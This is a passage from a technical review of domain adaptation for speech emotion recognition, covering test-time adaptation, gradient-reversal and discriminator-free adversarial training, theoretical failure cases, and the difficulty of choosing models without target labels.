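The mix of images in a batch also matters. In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), networks with batch normalisation were less stable than other networks when the data mixed different corruptions, perhaps because an average over noisy and foggy images represents neither well. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) shows that matching such averages after training can fail even when covariate shift holds and the class proportions are the same.

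Many speech networks, including wav2vec 2.0, mainly use layers that calculate the mean and standard deviation afresh from each recording. These have no stored values to replace, so adapting them requires another method. Entropy minimisation changes some of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities p_c is

$$-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

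With two classes, the entropy is 0.67 for a 60–40 prediction and zero for a certain one. The formula doesn't take into account whether the prediction is correct, so a network that gives the same answer to every clip with complete certainty has the lowest possible entropy.

### How test-time adaptation affects emotion recognisers

Dong, Jia and Dang (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested eleven methods on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. For the cross-corpus test, they used one of IEMOCAP and RAVDESS as the source and the other as the target, with only the four emotions the datasets share. On RAVDESS, accuracy was 37.8% without adaptation. Two methods improved it, three left it unchanged and six lowered it.

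The best method, T3A, reached 43.8%. It changes only how the final step represents each emotion, using the average features of the target clips that the network classifies most confidently. The second best, FOA, reached 40.9% by adding values to the input, adjusted to make predictions more confident and to bring the features' means and standard deviations closer to those of the source.

The worst method, LAME, which adjusts predictions so that similar clips get similar labels, had an accuracy of 28.7%. RAVDESS has 192 clips each of anger, happiness and sadness but only 96 of neutral speech, so a model that labelled every clip as one of the larger classes would score 28.6%. LAME's macro-F1 of 12% is also close to the 11% for such a model. The recogniser had apparently come to give almost every clip the same label. Three of the six entropy-minimisation methods fell to between 30% and 32%, with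 macro-F1 of 15% to 17%, which suggests they were also moving towards a single label.

The adapted models may have failed because the original model already favoured a few classes on RAVDESS, where its macro-F1 was only 26.7%, compared with 45.7% on IEMOCAP. Entropy minimisation would strengthen that bias by making the model more confident. Dong and colleagues instead blame the ambiguity of emotion, because entropy minimisation pushes the model towards a single confident answer although a clip may express several emotions. This may contribute, but if it were the main cause, the harm should be greater on IEMOCAP, whose conversations are probably more ambiguous than the acted sentences in RAVDESS. Accuracy on IEMOCAP was 50.0% without adaptation and stayed between 48.9% and 50.2% with every method.

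Adaptation also did little to help models transfer from acted to natural speech. When Dong and colleagues trained on the scripted scenes in IEMOCAP and tested on the improvised ones, the best methods raised accuracy from 51.3% to 51.5%, and the worst lowered it to 46.1%.

*EMO-TTA* (2025) reports more positive results. It adapts language models that accept audio, without changing their parameters, and reports consistent gains on six emotion benchmarks. T3A and FOA also leave the original network's parameters fixed. Such methods seem safer than entropy minimisation, although LAME leaves the parameters fixed too and did worst of all on RAVDESS.

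Without target labels, a developer can't tell whether a method will behave like T3A or like LAME. The model's confidence doesn't help, since several of these methods raise it whether or not the answers are correct. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) studies when a system should ask a person to label a test example, because adapting without any labels can reinforce the model's mistakes. Even a modest number of labels would help a developer choose a method. With 400 randomly chosen, labelled target clips, the standard error of each accuracy on RAVDESS would be about 2.4 points, which is small enough to reject LAME but too large to be sure that T3A beats the unadapted model.

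## How does domain-adversarial training work, and what has it gained?

Domain-adversarial training learns new features, whereas reweighting and normalisation start from measurements that someone has already chosen. A network can use the learned features to recognise the emotion in a clip but not the corpus it came from. The method raised scores in its first tests on emotional speech. In a 2026 test on pretrained speech features, with no labels from the target corpus for tuning, the original version lowered scores on average, while a newer variant raised them.

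### Three parts and one objective

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced the method in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, and Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) gave a fuller account in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It trains three parts together:

- Shared layers turn each input into a set of features.
- A label classifier predicts the label, such as the emotion, from these features.
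- A domain classifier predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target.

Only labelled source clips train the label classifier. The domain classifier needs no emotion labels, so it can learn from both corpora. If D(x) is the probability it gives that clip x came from the source, its loss is

$$L_{\text{domain}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_S}[\log D(x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_T}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

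This loss is zero if the domain classifier is always right and certain, and about 1.39 if it gives every clip a probability of one half. Writing L_label for the average loss of the label classifier on source clips, the whole objective is

$$\min_{\text{shared layers, label classifier}}\;\; \max_{\text{domain classifier}}\;\; L_{\text{label}} - \alpha\, L_{\text{domain}}$$

The domain classifier maximises this objective by lowering its own loss. The shared layers minimise it by lowering the label loss and raising the domain loss. The weight α, which most papers write as λ, sets how much raising the domain loss counts. After training, developers discard the domain classifier and use the shared layers and the label classifier.

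### One training update

Training software calculates a gradient for each parameter, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter rises. It then moves the parameter a small step in the opposite direction. The shared layers need to move the other way for the domain loss, and Ganin and Lempitsky arranged this with a gradient reversal layer between the shared layers and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradients that come back by −α. One update then goes as follows:

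1. The software draws a batch of examples, half from the source and half from the target. Ganin and colleagues used 128 images.
2. The shared layers compute features for the whole batch. The label classifier makes predictions for the source half, and the domain classifier for both halves.
3. Each classifier takes a step that lowers its own loss.
4. The shared layers combine the gradient of the label loss with the reversed gradient of the domain loss, and take one step.

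For a parameter θ in the shared layers and a step size μ, the last step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

Suppose θ controls how strongly a feature responds to an electrical hum that accompanies the angry clips in the source and never occurs in the target. Raising θ would lower both losses, with a gradient of −0.3 for the label loss and −0.5 for the domain loss. Ordinary training would raise θ. With α = 1, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so θ falls and the network responds less to the hum. With α = 0.5, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.25 = −0.05, so θ still rises and the network keeps learning the hum.

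Early in training the domain classifier has learned little, so its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore raised the weight gradually in their image experiments. If p is the share of training completed,

$$\alpha_p = \frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}} - 1$$

The weight starts at 0 and reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point. The schedule applies only to the shared layers, so the domain classifier learns at full speed throughout.

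### How the method relates to the bound

The training objective follows the first two terms of the bound on target error. Lowering the label loss reduces the source error, and raising the domain loss reduces the estimated difference between source and target inputs. The objective does not include the bound's third term, which is the lowest joint error that any single rule can achieve on the source and target.

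A domain classifier may fail only because it is too weak. Ganin and colleagues note that it must be at least as flexible as the label classifier for the theory to apply. As a further check, they trained new linear classifiers to tell domains apart using the finished features, then tested them on held-out examples. On Amazon reviews of different kinds of product, these classifiers distinguished the kinds less accurately after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

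Averaged over twelve pairs of product types, adversarial training raised the network's accuracy on the target only from 76.1% to 76.3%. Learning features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies, which uses no labels, raised the network without adversarial training to 80.3%, and adding adversarial training brought it to 81.3%. Yet the reconstruction features made the product types easier to tell apart than the raw data did. Ganin and colleagues write that this seems to contradict the theory. It does not strictly contradict it, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error, and the new features may have lowered the other two terms.

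The gains were much larger on images. When Ganin and colleagues trained on computer-generated house numbers and tested on photographs of real ones, the method closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between a network trained only on the generated images and one trained on labelled photographs. Digits suit the method well because they keep the same basic shape against any background, so one rule can be accurate on both datasets.

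### From acted dialogue to podcasts

Abdelwahab and Busso applied the method to emotion recognition. They used IEMOCAP and MSP-IMPROV, separately and together, as labelled sources and MSP-Podcast as the target. For each training run, they randomly drew as many of the 73,209 unlabelled podcast segments as there were labelled source clips. The weight stayed at zero for the first ten of 100 passes through the data and then rose to 1. They trained every network twenty times and averaged the results.

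The table shows the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of their deep network on 4,283 podcast sentences. The value before each arrow is without adversarial training, and the value after it is with adversarial training.

| Labelled training data | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.452 → 0.489 | 0.198 → 0.215 | 0.393 → 0.401 |
| MSP-IMPROV | 0.267 → 0.381 | 0.122 → 0.161 | 0.368 → 0.456 |
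| Both | 0.386 → 0.499 | 0.201 → 0.294 | 0.418 → 0.499 |
| MSP-Podcast itself | 0.776 | 0.294 | 0.697 |

With both sources, adversarial training closed 29% of the gap to the network trained on podcasts for arousal, 29% for dominance and all of it for valence. The target for valence was low, though, since even the network trained on podcasts reached only 0.294. In a shallower network, the method closed about the same share of the gap for arousal and dominance, and 71% for valence.

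The arousal gain also depends on the baseline. Without adversarial training, adding MSP-IMPROV to IEMOCAP lowered the CCC from 0.452 to 0.386. Compared with the higher baseline, IEMOCAP alone, the method closed 15% of the gap. It seems to have reversed much of the loss from mixing the two corpora, which helps a developer who cannot tell in advance which source to leave out.

With both sources, the ordinary correlation for arousal rose from 0.496 to 0.555. If the fit in the level and spread of the ratings had not improved, this rise would have lifted the CCC only to about 0.43, so more than half of the CCC gain came from the better fit. For valence, most of the CCC gain came from better ordering of the clips.

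Squared error tells a less favourable story. It rose in seven of the nine comparisons in the table, including all three for valence and all three for dominance. Both results can hold at once, because the formula for CCC is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{CCC} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{(m_p-m_t)^2+s_p^2+s_t^2}$$

If predictions spread out, s_p grows, and the CCC can rise even though the error rises too. This appears to have happened for valence. With both sources, adaptation raised the root mean squared error from 1.33 to 1.39 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.08 for the network trained on podcasts, yet the adapted network matched that network's CCC.

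Abdelwahab and Busso report the average gain as 27.3% in one place and 6.6% in another. The 6.6% is probably an absolute gain, since the mean difference in CCC over the nine comparisons is 0.066, or about 21% in relative terms. The researchers also improved these results by using target labels to choose the number of shared layers, which was one for arousal, two for valence and three for dominance. Some other settings failed to converge.

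### Replacing the domain classifier with a distance

Training is especially likely to have trouble converging when two corpora are easy to tell apart. A domain classifier that is always right and nearly certain passes back almost no gradient, so the shared layers get little information about how to change. In *Barking up the Right Tree*, Gideon, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019) tried the original method on emotion corpora and could not get it to converge reliably. They developed an alternative, ADDoG, which replaces the domain classifier with a network called a critic.

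The critic scores each clip, and training widens the gap by which the average score of target clips exceeds that of source clips. After every update, the software limits the critic's parameters to between −0.01 and 0.01, because the scores could otherwise grow indefinitely. The gap then estimates, up to a scale factor, the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. Suppose every source clip has a feature value of 0 and every target clip a value of 5. If the target clips move to 3, a classifier can still tell the two corpora apart perfectly, but the distance falls from 5 to 3. The shared layers can therefore make progress long before the corpora overlap. ADDoG updates the critic five times for each update of the shared layers and the emotion classifier.

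Gideon and colleagues tested ADDoG on three classes of valence (low, middle and high), where chance unweighted average recall (UAR) is 33%. Across fifty runs, ADDoG raised UAR on IEMOCAP from 43.9% to 47.4% with MSP-IMPROV as the source, and on MSP-IMPROV from 43.2% to 44.4% with IEMOCAP as the source. The standard deviation between runs fell from 2.2 to 0.9 percentage points in the first case and from 1.2 to 0.7 in the second. More stable training matters because a developer without target labels can't tell which runs are good.

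The gains are statistically significant but small. The baseline is a network that ignores unlabelled data, so the results do not show that ADDoG beats the original method when that method converges. Gideon and colleagues left out arousal because preliminary experiments had shown no benefit for it.

They also added between 200 and 3,200 labelled target clips, and ADDoG's advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. When the target was phone calls from a study of bipolar disorder, ADDoG helped about as much as doubling the number of labelled calls, as long as there were 800 or fewer. With 3,200 labelled calls and IEMOCAP as the source, it did significantly worse than a network trained on the calls alone. MADDoG, a version with a separate critic output for each corpus, did best when IEMOCAP and MSP-IMPROV were both sources and some calls had labels. Without labelled calls, ADDoG did better.

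### Other languages and self-supervised variants

Latif, Qadir and Bilal (2019), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition*, applied adversarial training to pairs of languages. They trained one network to compress speech in the source language and another to compress speech in the target language, then adjusted the source network until a discriminator could not tell its output from the target network's. They then trained a conventional classifier on the adjusted source features to distinguish positive from negative valence. With two classes, random guessing gives an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 50%.

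| Source | Target | Standard acoustic measurements | Adversarial features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German (EMO-DB) | Urdu | 57.8 | 64.2 |
| English (SAVEE) | Urdu | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| Italian (EMOVO) | Urdu | 40.1 | 50.5 |
| Urdu | German (EMO-DB) | 55.1 | 64.5 |
| Urdu | English (SAVEE) | 43.7 | 51.8 |
| Urdu | Italian (EMOVO) | 50.8 | 59.8 |

UAR rose by 6 to 10 points in every pair. But in three pairs it started below chance and ended within about 2 points of chance, so the adapted classifier was still almost useless. The gains in the other three are more meaningful. Some of the improvement may come from the compression networks rather than the adversarial step, because the baseline used neither.

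Latif, Rana and colleagues later used two discriminators in *Self Supervised Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Cross-Corpus and Cross-Language Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022), arguing that a single one may miss complex structure such as emotion. Their system can also pretrain on unlabelled speech by learning to generate synthetic emotional data. With this pretraining, it reached accuracy comparable to ADDoG's using 15–20% fewer labelled source clips, a modest reduction in labelling.

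### Matching statistics directly

Other methods reduce the difference between corpora without a second network. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the average features of source and target, usually after a transformation that makes the averages also reflect differences in spread and shape. Correlation alignment compares covariances, which describe how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Training minimises the sum of the chosen difference and the label loss. This avoids the instability of adversarial training, but can only remove differences that the chosen statistic captures.

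Domain-adversarial training and matching methods have performed similarly. *Towards Domain-Specific Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Approach* (Zhao, Zong and colleagues, 2023) compared them on every pair of EMO-DB, eNTERFACE and the Chinese corpus CASIA, with five emotions per pair and a chance UAR of 20%. Without adaptation, an image network applied to pictures of the sound spectrum averaged 33.5%. Two matching methods based on maximum mean discrepancy reached 38.6% and 40.0%. Gradient reversal reached 39.5%, and CDAN, a variant whose domain classifier also uses the predicted emotions, reached 39.1%.

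All these gains may be inflated. For each method, the researchers tried about 40 values of the trade-off weight and apparently reported the best result, which in effect uses the target labels to choose the weight. If scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 40 would be about 4 points above the average even if adaptation had no effect.

### Do the gains survive on pretrained speech features?

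Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026), in *Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification*, ran a stricter test. They kept the parameters of HuBERT, a pretrained speech network similar to wav2vec 2.0, fixed and trained only a small network on its features. They tuned everything on source data and averaged three runs. The English test used four emotions and the six ordered pairs of CREMA-D, IEMOCAP and MSP-Podcast. The cross-language test used six or seven emotions and the twelve ordered pairs of CREMA-D, EMO-DB, EMOVO and CaFE, a French corpus.

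Besides gradient reversal and CDAN, they tested DALN, a method from image recognition that has no domain classifier. It uses the emotion classifier's predictions, arranged in a table with a row for each clip and a column for each emotion. The nuclear norm of this table, the sum of its singular values, is large when the predictions are both confident and varied. For four clips and two emotions, it is 2.83 if the classifier is certain and assigns two clips to each emotion, 2.00 if it is certain and assigns all four to the same emotion, and 1.41 if it gives both emotions equal probability for every clip. Entropy, which several test-time methods minimise, is the same in the first two cases. DALN trains the shared layers to make the norm on target clips as large as on source clips, while the emotion classifier is trained to widen the difference.

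The table gives the change in target UAR, in percentage points, compared with no adaptation:

| Method | English pairs, average | English pairs improved | Cross-language pairs, average | Cross-language pairs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | −0.1 | 3 of 6 | −8.2 | 2 of 12 |
| CDAN | +2.1 | 4 of 6 | −0.2 | 5 of 12 |
| DALN | +7.3 | 5 of 6 | +5.0 | 8 of 12 |

Gradient reversal did the most harm in transfer from French to German, where unweighted average recall (UAR) fell from 51.3% to 25.7%. Its largest gain was 12.1 points, from Italian to English.

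When MSP-Podcast was the target, there was no gap to close, because a network trained on it scored 37.4% and unadapted networks trained on the other English corpora scored 38.5% and 39.2%. On the four English pairs with a different target, DALN closed about 35% of the gap between an unadapted network and one trained on the target, while gradient reversal closed about 2%. It is unclear how DALN would do on natural speech that is mostly neutral. Because it pushes for varied predictions, it could label neutral speech with emotions that nobody expressed.

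The comparison may be somewhat unfair to gradient reversal, because a lower weight might have harmed performance less. Kaloga and Kodrasi tuned how fast its weight rose, but even the slowest schedule ends at 0.46, whereas they allowed weights as low as 0.1 for DALN and CDAN.

The results also don't show that pretrained features are why the earlier gains disappeared. Abdelwahab and Busso used hand-designed measurements, but they also had some help from target labels and far more unlabelled target speech than a corpus such as EMOVO, which has 588 clips.

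Gradient reversal achieved equally little when it was used to remove information about the speaker's identity instead of the corpus. In *SISER*, Choi, Kang and Kim (2026) partly retrained wav2vec 2.0 on IEMOCAP and tested it on new speakers from the same corpus. Adding gradient reversal changed accuracy, averaged over four emotions, from 56.5% to 57.0% on the test speakers and from 59.2% to 58.9% on the validation speakers. Test accuracy was 60.6% with a different objective, which trains the features until the speaker classifier gives every speaker the same probability.

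Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each objective rewards. Gradient reversal rewards any features that make the speaker classifier wrong, including features that make one speaker look like another. The classifier can learn that swap at its next updates, so training may cycle without removing the information. The same can happen with two corpora, since reversing the answers of a domain classifier that is always wrong would identify the corpus correctly every time. Using a much stronger speaker classifier in place of a small one also raised accuracy by about 6 points on one of the ten data splits. The experiment used only IEMOCAP, so it does not show whether the equal-probability objective would also help on a new corpus.

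## Why can making two datasets look alike increase the error?

Domain-adversarial training makes the features of two datasets hard to tell apart, but this sometimes makes the model worse. In one transfer from French to German speech, training with gradient reversal halved the score on German. One reason is that the domain classifier never uses target labels. Even if it can only guess which dataset a clip came from, the angry clips in one dataset may have the same features as the calm clips in the other. When the datasets contain different shares of angry clips, matching their features exactly makes some errors unavoidable.

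### A perfect match that reverses every label

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. A rule that labels inputs positive if they fall between −½ and 1½ is correct on every input in both datasets.

Now add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both datasets become uniform between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than guess. But the source positives now lie above ½ and the target positives below it. Whatever label a rule gives to a value, it is right in one dataset and wrong in the other, so for every rule f

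$$R_S(f) + R_T(f) = 1$$

A rule with 10% source error has 90% target error, and a rule with no source error gets every target example wrong. The bound on target error still holds, but its third term, the lowest combined source and target error any single rule can achieve, has risen from 0 to 1.

Leaving the inputs unchanged would have been safer. An interval that is perfect on the source would then start at −½ and end somewhere above 0, and its target error would be at most 50% wherever it ended. Subtracting each dataset's own mean, a common form of normalisation, lines up these two datasets in exactly the same way as the harmful mapping.

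A different mapping would have worked, one that still adds 1 to source inputs but replaces each target input x with 2 − x. Both datasets are again uniform between 0 and 1, but now the positives lie above ½ in both. Without target labels, adversarial training has no basis for choosing between the two mappings, because both give the datasets the same feature distribution and allow zero source error.

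### Keeping the wrong cue

Features can also fail because of the information they leave out. Johansson and colleagues describe a case where each example has two measurements, both between −1 and 1. In both datasets, an example is labeled positive if its second measurement is above zero, so covariate shift holds. The two measurements always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target.

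Each measurement on its own has the same distribution in both datasets, and each predicts the source labels perfectly. A network that keeps only the second measurement classifies every target example correctly, while one that keeps only the first gets them all wrong. Keeping both would reveal which dataset an example came from, so adversarial training pushes the network to drop one, but the data can't be used to tell which one it should drop.

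Adversarial training does worse on the earlier example of a vocal cue and an electrical hum. The vocal cue was right in 80% of clips in both corpora, and the hum in 95% of source clips but only 50% of target clips. Suppose half the clips in each corpus are angry and half have the hum. The two cues then point to the same emotion in 77% of source clips and 50% of target clips, so a domain classifier with access to both can use their agreement to help tell the corpora apart. Either cue alone doesn't help it, because each is equally common in both corpora. Since the hum gives a source error of 5% and the vocal cue 20%, the training objective is lowest for a network that keeps only the hum. Adversarial training may therefore strengthen a shortcut that is equally common in both corpora, even though it can remove one that is more common in one of them.

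### Different class proportions make errors unavoidable

Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for tasks with two classes. Write Z for the features and d_JS for the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the class proportions differ by at least as much as the features on this measure, then

$$R_S(f) + R_T(f) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{JS}\big(P_S(y), P_T(y)\big) - d_{JS}\big(P_S(Z), P_T(Z)\big)\Big)^2$$

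Suppose 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive. With H(p) for the entropy, in bits, of a two-way split with shares p and 1 − p, the squared distance between the class proportions is

$$H(0.7) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(0.5) + H(0.9)\big) = 0.881 - 0.735 \approx 0.147$$

If the features match exactly, the second distance is zero and the joint error is at least half of 0.147, or about 7%.

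A more direct argument, which uses a step from their proof, gives a much higher figure. Identical features force a rule to predict "positive" at the same rate r in both datasets. Its error in each dataset is at least the difference between r and the true share of positives, so

$$R_S(f) + R_T(f) \;\ge\; |r - 0.5| + |0.9 - r| \;\ge\; 0.4$$

A rule that is perfect on the source calls half of the target positive, so out of every 100 target examples, it misses at least 40 of the 90 positives. That is an error rate of at least 40%, compared with 10% for always answering "positive". Unweighted average recall (UAR) suffers less, because the rule could still find every negative and 56% of the positives, for a UAR of 78%. But if the two classes looked the same in both datasets and were easy to separate, a model trained on the source without alignment could have scored 100%.

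With more classes, the minimum joint error is half the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions. Imperfect alignment lowers this minimum. If the best possible domain classifier correctly identifies which dataset a clip came from 60% of the time, the rates of positive predictions can differ by up to 20 points, and the minimum falls from 40% to 20%. In the depression corpora that Polak and colleagues pooled, the share of depressed speakers ranged from 11% to 52%, so exactly aligning the two corpora at the extremes would result in a joint error of at least 41%.

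### What happens with handwritten and printed digits

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect using gradient reversal on three digit-image datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose class proportions differ. In all four transfers they tried, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

The decline alone doesn't prove that class proportions were the cause, since training could also have matched the wrong digits to each other. A second experiment tested the effect of class proportions more directly, with MNIST as the source and USPS as the target. In one version, the researchers removed 70% of the source images of digits 0 to 4. In the other, they kept only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the source zeros. If the affected digits originally made up half of each dataset, the removal reduced them to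 23% of the source, and an exact match would force a joint error of at least 27%. The decline in target accuracy was larger in both versions, as the theory predicts.

Johansson and colleagues changed the target instead. They kept all ten digits in the source, MNIST, and removed digits one at a time from a target that also came from MNIST. A model trained on the source alone should do well, because the source contains everything in the target. Adversarial training did steadily worse as they removed more digits. When the target was MNIST-M, which superimposes the digits on photographs, adversarial training helped at first, but as they removed more digits it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

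When the adversarial features were kept fixed and only the final classifier was retrained using target labels, the classifier did almost as well as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The features therefore still distinguished the digits, so lost information was not the main problem. Some target digits probably had features that the source classifier associated with other digits.

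### Aligning each class separately

One response is to match angry clips with angry clips and calm clips with calm clips, so that differences in class proportions no longer matter. But this requires labels for the target dataset, which developers don't have, so they have to use the model's own predictions instead.

*Target Consistency for Domain Adaptation* (Ouali, Bouvier and colleagues, 2020) trains one domain classifier per class. Each classifier is trained on the source images of its class and on all target images, weighted by the model's predicted probability that they belong to that class. If the model mistakes a target image of a pen for a mug, this training moves the pen's features closer to those of source mugs and reinforces the mistake.

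To counter this, Ouali and colleagues also trained the network to give the same prediction for a target image and for altered copies of it, such as copies that are rotated or differ in brightness. Suppose the network mistook the pen for a mug because of the pen's orientation. It may label rotated copies correctly, and training for consistency can then correct the original prediction and move the pen to the right domain classifier. The method depends on the cluster assumption, that examples close together usually belong to the same class, and on alterations that preserve the label. Rotating a pen can reasonably be expected to preserve its label, but changing the pitch of a voice is less safe because it may change the emotion people hear.

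Class-by-class alignment can also do harm when covariate shift holds and every predicted label is correct. Suppose 90% of loud clips and 30% of quiet clips are angry in both corpora, but loud clips make up 50% of the source and 20% of the target. Labeling loud clips angry and quiet clips not angry is right for 80% of source clips and 74% of target clips. Among angry clips, 75% are loud in the source but only 43% in the target. If loudness is the only input, the network can match these distributions exactly only by ignoring loudness. It would then label every clip angry, because 60% of source clips are, and its target accuracy would fall to 42%.

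The evidence for conditioning on predicted classes, as CDAN does, is mixed. CDAN did better than plain gradient reversal in Kaloga and Kodrasi's speech tests. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, found little difference between the two methods on two image benchmarks. Averaged over each benchmark's transfers, CDAN scored 85.3% and gradient reversal 86.7% on Office31, which contains pictures of office objects. On OfficeHome, which ranges from clip art to photographs, CDAN scored 66.0% and gradient reversal 65.7%. Gradient reversal did better from MNIST to MNIST-M, scoring 93.8% against CDAN's 88.1%.

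### Reweighting the classes before aligning

Another response is to reweight the source to match the target's class proportions before aligning them. In the example where the source has 50% positives and the target has 90%, each source positive would get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each negative 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The weighted source then has 90% positives, and exact alignment no longer forces any errors.

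The 90% is hard to estimate without target labels. Zhao and colleagues note that work on estimating class proportions typically assumes label shift. If label shift held for the original inputs, developers could correct for the proportions without aligning anything. If it holds only after alignment, estimating the proportions requires aligned features, but aligning the features requires the estimate. Updating the two in turn may help, but it can also settle on a wrong answer.

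Any error in the estimated share of positives limits how low the joint error can go. If developers estimate 75% positives when the true share is 90%, an exact match between the weighted source and the target forces a joint error of at least 15%, which is still better than the 40% without weights. Zhao and colleagues also cite methods that allow the inputs within classes to change, but these methods assume that the changes follow a particular mathematical form.

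### Requiring coverage instead of equality

Johansson and colleagues argue that the source only needs enough examples wherever target examples occur, even if the two distributions differ. They compare two problems. In the first, the source covers the whole target but in different proportions, so under covariate shift a model can learn everything it needs. In the second, part of the target lies where there are almost no source examples. The maximum mean discrepancy between source and target is larger for the first problem, so training that reduces this measure penalizes that problem more, even though it needs less correction.

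Their alternative measure counts only the excess of target over source examples in places where source examples are rare. It is 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second. They use it in a new bound that holds under covariate shift:

$$R_T(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[w(Z)\,\ell\big] + M\,d_{\text{supp}} + \eta$$

The first term is the source error, weighted to resemble the target wherever source examples are common enough. In the second term, d_supp measures the lack of coverage and M is the largest possible loss. The last term, η, is the extra target error from information that the features discard. Developers can estimate the first two terms without target labels, but not η. In the example with two measurements, a network that keeps only the first measurement has no source error and complete coverage, so η accounts for its entire 100% target error.

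Relaxed alignment allows the right arrangement when class proportions differ, but it also allows more wrong ones. With 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target, every target example could have the features of a source negative, and the source would still cover the target completely. A classifier that was correct on the source would then label every target example negative and be wrong on 90% of them.

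The source data don't always have to cover the target's original inputs either. MNIST contains no colour images, so it covers none of MNIST-M. Yet Johansson and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy on MNIST-M rose from a little over 55% with MNIST data alone to more than 80% when unlabelled MNIST-M images were added. The two datasets share digit shapes, which the network can find.

### Choosing a model without target labels

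All of these methods have settings, such as the weight on alignment and the length of training. In the digit experiments, the best time to stop training was within the first ten iterations, but finding this out required target labels. Source accuracy is a poor guide because it kept rising while target accuracy fell.

Researchers have proposed scores that need no target labels:

- Reverse validation labels the target with the adapted model, trains a second model from the target back to the source, and tests it on the true source labels.
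- Deep embedded validation (DEV), which You, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, weights held-out source errors by how much each example resembles the target.
- Soft neighbourhood density is high when each target example has features close to those of many others.
- Information maximisation rewards predictions that are individually confident and varied overall. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions.

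Each of these can give a high score to a bad model. In the first example from Zhao and colleagues, the adapted model reverses every target label. A second model trained on those labels with the same mapping reverses them back, so it scores 100% on the source. Soft neighbourhood density can be high if the network gives every example the same features. Information maximisation can favour a worse model when the classes are unequal. If 90% of the target is positive, a model that is always right and certain scores 0.33, while one that is equally certain but calls half of the examples positive scores 0.69. Exact alignment with a balanced source also makes half of the predictions positive.

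The organisers of VisDA, a contest in adapting models from synthetic to real images, avoided the problem by releasing a third dataset for choosing models. This dataset was labelled and differed from both the source and the target. A speech developer could likewise tune on a third corpus. This works if the settings that suit the third corpus also suit the target.

### How much the choice costs

Published comparisons have mostly avoided this problem by using target labels to choose models. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 conference papers on unsupervised adaptation from 2015 to 2021. Official code was available for 35 of them, and in 30 cases it selected models by their accuracy on labelled target data. Six papers reported using reverse validation, DEV or an earlier method that also weights source errors, but the code for five of them used target labels instead. The practice has continued.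 *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) chose its own models without target labels, but notes that all the methods it compared against reported their best target accuracy.

Musgrave and colleagues retested methods from 20 papers, trying 100 random settings for each method on each transfer. Even when they used target labels for tuning, newer methods had a smaller advantage than their papers reported. The largest lead any method had over gradient reversal on a single transfer was 5.6 points on Office31 and 7.9 on OfficeHome. Papers from 2021 reported corresponding leads averaging 15.7 and 20.3 points.

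Without target labels, the losses were larger than these differences. The table shows the average target accuracy over eleven transfers when each score was used to choose among all methods and settings. The second column excludes models whose source accuracy was below 98% of the unadapted model's.

| How the model was chosen | All models | Models with good source accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Information maximisation | 68.2 | 68.7 |
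| DEV | 3.1 | 67.5 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| The same score, reversed | 44.2 | 63.8 |

With target labels, the best models averaged about 82% accuracy. The unadapted models averaged 71.5% on the same transfers, so on average a developer using any of these scores would have done better not to adapt. The unadapted figure comes from a separate set of target images, but accuracy on that set tended to be slightly lower, so the difference in images probably doesn't explain the result.

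Choosing only the settings of one method is easier. Compared with using target labels, gradient reversal lost 5.5 points when its settings were chosen with DEV and 9.3 with information maximisation. The smallest loss was 1.2 points, for a method called BSP with information maximisation. But BSP had little improvement to lose, because even with target labels it was only 1.2 points better than no adaptation on Office31 and 0.5 points worse on OfficeHome.

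The same team later compared eight scores on a million saved models in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022). The largest test on medical images is *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (2026), in which Xiong, Gallée and colleagues compared 13 scores. They used ten adaptation methods to train more than 80,000 models on eleven pairs of datasets of brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images. The models chosen using target labels averaged a UAR of 84.5%. Those chosen using the best score for each pair averaged 78.2%, and finding out which score is best also requires target labels.

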